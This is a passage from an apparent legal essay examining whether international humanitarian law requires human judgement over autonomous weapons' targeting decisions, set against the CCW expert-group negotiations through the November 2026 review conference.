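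Suppose the munition now has a camera, a map of medical sites and software that estimates casualties, and that in tests its decisions have been at least as good as those of experienced targeting officers. It identifies the clinic and estimates that the blast will injure two or three patients. It weighs this against the threat from a radar that is guiding missiles towards friendly aircraft, finds no safer way to attack in time, and strikes. For Jensen, the attack is lawful if the munition has applied the rules correctly, just as it would be if an officer had made the same decision on the same information. The attack does not meet the ICRC's standard, however good the estimate was, because the commander made a judgement about the district four hours earlier, but no person judged whether destroying this radar justified injuring these patients.

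If the munition had sent its pictures to an officer who had time to think and approved the strike, the ICRC's objection would largely disappear, although the same patients would be injured. Jensen could fairly ask what the patients had gained from the officer's involvement. The ICRC would probably also accept the original, simpler munition for a short search over empty desert, because the commander could then foresee at launch almost everything it might encounter.

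### Whose duty, and whose judgement

Jensen's opponents argue that Article 57 addresses people, because it requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify, choose and refrain. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the ICRC's arms unit, said in 2018, in a remark DiNapoli quotes, "It is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it." One passage in Jensen's own work does not help his case, because it includes an autonomous weapon system among "those who execute the attacks", on whom responsibility falls, and a munition cannot owe a legal duty.

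A better version of Jensen's argument is that people can carry out a duty with a tool, as a gunner does when he verifies a target by radar. Article 57 does not specify how much of the work the tool may do, so a commander could verify targets by sending a machine she has good reason to trust. But she would still be exercising a form of human control, because she would need to know where the machine fails and keep it away from places it cannot handle.

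Proportionality is more difficult. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that the law "does not impose a specific calculation" but imposes a duty to deliberate about the loss of lives and property. If he is right, a machine could reach the same answer as a good commander and the duty would still be unfulfilled. Jensen might reply that deliberation protects nobody unless it leads to better decisions. Even so, Asaro's view contradicts Jensen's claim that the content of the rule is undisputed.

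*The human nature of international humanitarian law* shows how easily people turn proportionality into a measurement. It explains that, for those who favour the "best protection possible", the best application of proportionality accomplishes the mission with the least collateral damage. That is closer to the separate duty to minimise harm. A machine might find a way to destroy a supply truck while killing four civilians instead of nine, but somebody would still have to decide whether destroying the truck was worth four lives.

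This causes a problem for the weapons reviews Jensen relies on. Reviewers need precise labels to test a weapon, just as programmers need them to train it, and such labels hardly exist for proportionality. Reviewers could test the weapon on cases where experienced commanders agree, and it might do well on those, but the clinic is probably not one of them. They could instead accept any decision a reasonable commander might have made, which is roughly the latitude human commanders get. But then whoever set the software's weights would have decided in advance, for every clinic the weapon might encounter, a question the law leaves to commanders case by case.

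### Control without approving each target

Two US Army lawyers have tried to define meaningful human control in a way that commanders could live with. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller defines it as the control a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. Commanders do not pull every trigger, but they are responsible for the operation as a whole, so this goes some way towards answering Crootof's question. Miller would require designers to ensure that commanders can do three things:

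- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain it to their forces;
- limit, at a minimum, when and where it operates;
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as no-fire areas, or assign a person to supervise the weapon. Because the enemy may jam the radio link, she should also decide beforehand whether the weapon keeps attacking or stops when it loses contact.

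This is practical advice, and most of it would fit into the kind of review Jensen wants. The main difference is that Miller makes limits on time and place compulsory. But his approach would not fully solve the problem of the clinic. The commander could put a clinic on the list of forbidden targets only if her staff knew about it, and they would not know about one that had opened in a tent that morning.

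DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, and to stop talking about "the loop". He considers control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it while designing and testing a system, operating it, and overseeing it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He rejects a general requirement that someone be able to intervene, partly because states already use defensive weapons that may fire before anyone can react. By his definition, even C-RAM in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful human control, because engineers have built their judgement into the software and tested it.

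Moving control to an earlier stage has some merit. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls last-minute human overrides the "least trustworthy" way to fix a system's errors in combat, where time is short and decisions are often irreversible. Bo raises a similar doubt about software that only advises on targets, since a person may remain in the loop in theory without really exercising judgement. DiNapoli cites the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station was steering. The Navy blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely.

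DiNapoli defends human control because he thinks human involvement on one side is necessary "in order to recognize humanity on the other". His argument does not depend on machines breaking the law, and he thinks they may well surpass people at important parts of distinction and proportionality. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. He considers the strike lawful, but one block further on there would have been no civilians, and a human might have waited.

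The example does not fully support the demand for human control. If the drone had information on where the fighters were going and could have waited without military disadvantage, firing early probably broke the duty to take feasible precautions. A programmer could also program the drone to wait. Moreover, DiNapoli's definition would not guarantee that any human saw the civilians, because it accepts good testing and general oversight in place of a decision about each strike. His standard is therefore too weak if the aim is for a human to recognise the humanity of the people on the other side. If the standard is enough, he and Jensen disagree largely about what to call careful testing and supervision.

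DiNapoli does go beyond Jensen on software that finds or recommends targets but is not itself a weapon. In 2020 the US Army tested three such systems together. TITAN gathered targeting data, Prometheus turned the data into coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Michael Meier, a senior Army legal adviser, pointed out that none of them was a weapon system. They therefore fell outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and would never have received a weapons review, the safeguard Jensen's argument depends on.

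## The Geneva talks and what they show about the law

Jensen bases his claim about human decisions largely on what governments have said at the CCW meetings in Geneva. In the summary of his main article, he concludes from their disagreement that the law "does not currently require a human decision", though states may yet agree that it should. He implicitly assumes that a rule does not exist if states have not agreed on it.

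### The statements of 2019

Much of the evidence comes from statements to the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2019. In his article on precautions, Jensen cites Greece and Germany, which held that the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. He contrasts them with the United Kingdom, which wanted evidence that existing law was failing and told other governments to meet their present obligations before "pressing for bespoke legislation for as-yet undefined capabilities". British delegates also doubted that direct human involvement in "every detailed action" of a weapon would always be practical or desirable. Jensen also cites Paul Ney's speech, in which Ney said that human control is only a means to an end.

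Jensen concludes that states do not agree on how much human control the law demands. His argument needs a stronger finding, because governments that disagree about the amount may all think the law requires some, and the statements mostly suggest that they do. Greece and Germany said outright that the law requires it. The United Kingdom wanted people to exercise control throughout a weapon's life. Even Ney called human control useful, and in these statements none of the four governments defended a weapon that nobody controls. The statements do show that states had not agreed that a human must approve each target.

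### From disagreement to permission

Jensen's inference is strong against the claim that a new customary rule has emerged, because a rule that major military powers openly doubt is unlikely to qualify as custom. It is weaker against the ICRC, which derives the need for human judgement from existing targeting duties, because states can disagree about what a duty means without cancelling it.

There are similar disputes elsewhere in the law of targeting. The United States holds that oil facilities can be military objectives if the income from them sustains the enemy's war effort, but many other states think this reading is too broad. Their disagreement does not make the facilities lawful targets, because that still depends on what the definition of a military objective means.

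Lawyers normally interpret a treaty by reading its words in context and in light of its purpose. They also consider any later agreement between the parties on its interpretation, but they can interpret the text without one. The United States, Israel and Turkey belong to the CCW but not to Additional Protocol I, so their views carry little weight in interpreting the Protocol. Their views matter more for the customary version of Article 57, which Jensen thinks binds everyone. His argument is somewhat stronger there because the practice and opinions of states shape what a customary duty contains.

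Jensen's implicit step also relies on the default that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The classic authority is a 1927 judgment about a collision between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. Turkey had put a French officer on trial, and France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting this. The Permanent Court of International Justice refused to presume restrictions on a state's independence, so France had to find a rule against the trial, and it could not. By the same reasoning, Jensen's opponents have to find a rule that forbids autonomous weapons.

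Many international lawyers think this default is too crude, especially for war. Additional Protocol I limits the right to choose methods or means of warfare and contains the Martens Clause. The CCW GGE on LAWS included both principles in its rolling text. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons partly supports Jensen, because it observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. But the opinion also shows that general rules can rule out most uses of a weapon that no treaty bans. The Court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, yet held that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, and left open only an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake.

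Even if the law permits whatever it does not forbid, that default does little to help Jensen on Article 57, which imposes duties to act. A commander who has to show that she did everything feasible to verify a target cannot do so by pointing out that no rule forbids machines.

### What states have agreed since

In November 2019, before either of Jensen's articles appeared, the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Interaction between people and machines should ensure that weapons comply with the law, but it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. This wording was loose enough for both Greece and the United Kingdom to accept. The principles are not binding, and none requires a human to choose the target.

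The rolling text went further. In the version of 18 December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. "Needed" is a stronger word than Ney's "useful". It is also hard to square with Jensen's view that regulators should not care who or what brings about compliance. The draft lists measures by which states should ensure such control:

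- A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
- The people responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.

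The third measure would restrict weapons that learn during a mission. Jensen would allow such weapons if they passed further reviews. Another passage places the law's obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

Yet the same draft supports Jensen on the narrowest question, whether the law requires a human to approve each target. It sets conditions for lawfully using weapons that it defines as choosing and engaging targets without an operator's intervention. If the law required a human to approve each target, every weapon in that definition would be illegal and most of the conditions would be pointless. The drafters therefore seem to have had a looser kind of control in mind. The draft does not settle when the human has to make the legal assessment, or whether an assessment at launch is enough for a munition that searches for hours.

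The agreement was also provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates at the September 2025 session were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

Many governments nevertheless thought the text was good enough to negotiate from. At that session Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In August, Stop Killer Robots still counted just over 70,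 not all of them parties to the CCW.

### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of remarks by its chair, Robert in den Bosch, to the conference's preparatory committee. Under the report, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, and place appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The same article says states should also be able to stop or disable the weapons as far as possible, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

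Turkey joined the consensus but stated its own interpretation of the text. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is closer to Jensen's position than to the campaigners'. The first supports him less than it appears to, because the ICRC also denies that it is proposing a new standard when it derives human judgement from the targeting rules. Jensen and the ICRC could both accept the first point and still disagree about what existing law requires.

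A few days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework and welcomed its emphasis on the role of humans. The ICRC wanted to keep the existing elements but add bans. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that the group had merely confirmed general principles without agreeing on specific prohibitions or limits. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

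### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The Assembly's resolution the previous year had called only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

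There were three proposals for a mandate. In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, much as the United Kingdom had argued in 2019. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their proposal did not specify any prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable for a protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes his proposal as coming amid broad support for international controls.

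| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, gives the most detailed account of the drafting. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave ground step by step through the final night. Their "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By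 about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the adopted final document, the instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of the law of armed conflict that apply to autonomous weapons, and how to implement them. The expert group will consider how existing law applies and whether states need to codify or develop it. It will report in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate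 goes somewhat further than the 2023 one, which let the group write only the elements of an instrument. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements.

The final document does not name the states that objected to a stronger mandate, so their roles are known only from reporting. Farge (2026), writing for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that resisted binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules. Løvold also blames Russia for the last changes and adds that the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week. His account does not mention Israel, whose part in the final drafting is unclear.

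Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Reuters that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, although it was somewhat encouraged by how many states favoured negotiations. But the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces.

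### Jensen's account after the conference

The talks have so far supported Jensen's view that no new rule exists. Six years after his articles, states still have no binding agreement that requires a human decision. Under its new mandate, the expert group must consider whether the law needs developing, which leaves much of his question open.

The campaign for a treaty does not prove Jensen's view that existing law does not require human control, because treaties often write down duties that states already have. Jensen himself reads Article 57(2) as a codification of customary law, and several drafts at the November conference proposed to "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. In March 2026, as ThePrint reported, Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough, while other states wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability. A state that votes for negotiations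 may think the duty is missing, or only that it is too vague. The 163 votes in October therefore do not show whether those governments believe the law already requires human control.

In the summary of his article on precautions, Jensen found a "complete lack of consensus on the requirement of human control", which is no longer a fair description of the debate. The parties, including the United States and Russia, have now endorsed elements that place autonomous weapons under responsible human command and limit where, when and against what the weapons may operate. They still dispute how much control is enough, whether to ban some weapons outright, and whether any of these measures should be binding.

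Opposition to a treaty is poor evidence that a state opposes human control, as Japan's position shows. In 2024 its government told the United Nations that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, and that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It also said it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. Counting only the supporters of a treaty would therefore misclassify Japan on Jensen's question about human control.

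Russia's behaviour is even weaker evidence about the law. Its head of delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. A government may refuse to negotiate because it wants to avoid new limits, distrusts the forum, or thinks the existing rules are adequate. None of these reasons shows how it interprets the duty to verify a target. If one delegation can prevent consensus for reasons unrelated to the law, a lack of consensus is poor evidence of what the law requires.

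How armies use these weapons will probably matter more. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts. If states use such weapons openly and other governments do not protest, practice will move towards Jensen's view without any decision in Geneva. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and other governments object that no human judged the attack, their protests will be better evidence for the ICRC's reading than another paragraph in the rolling text.
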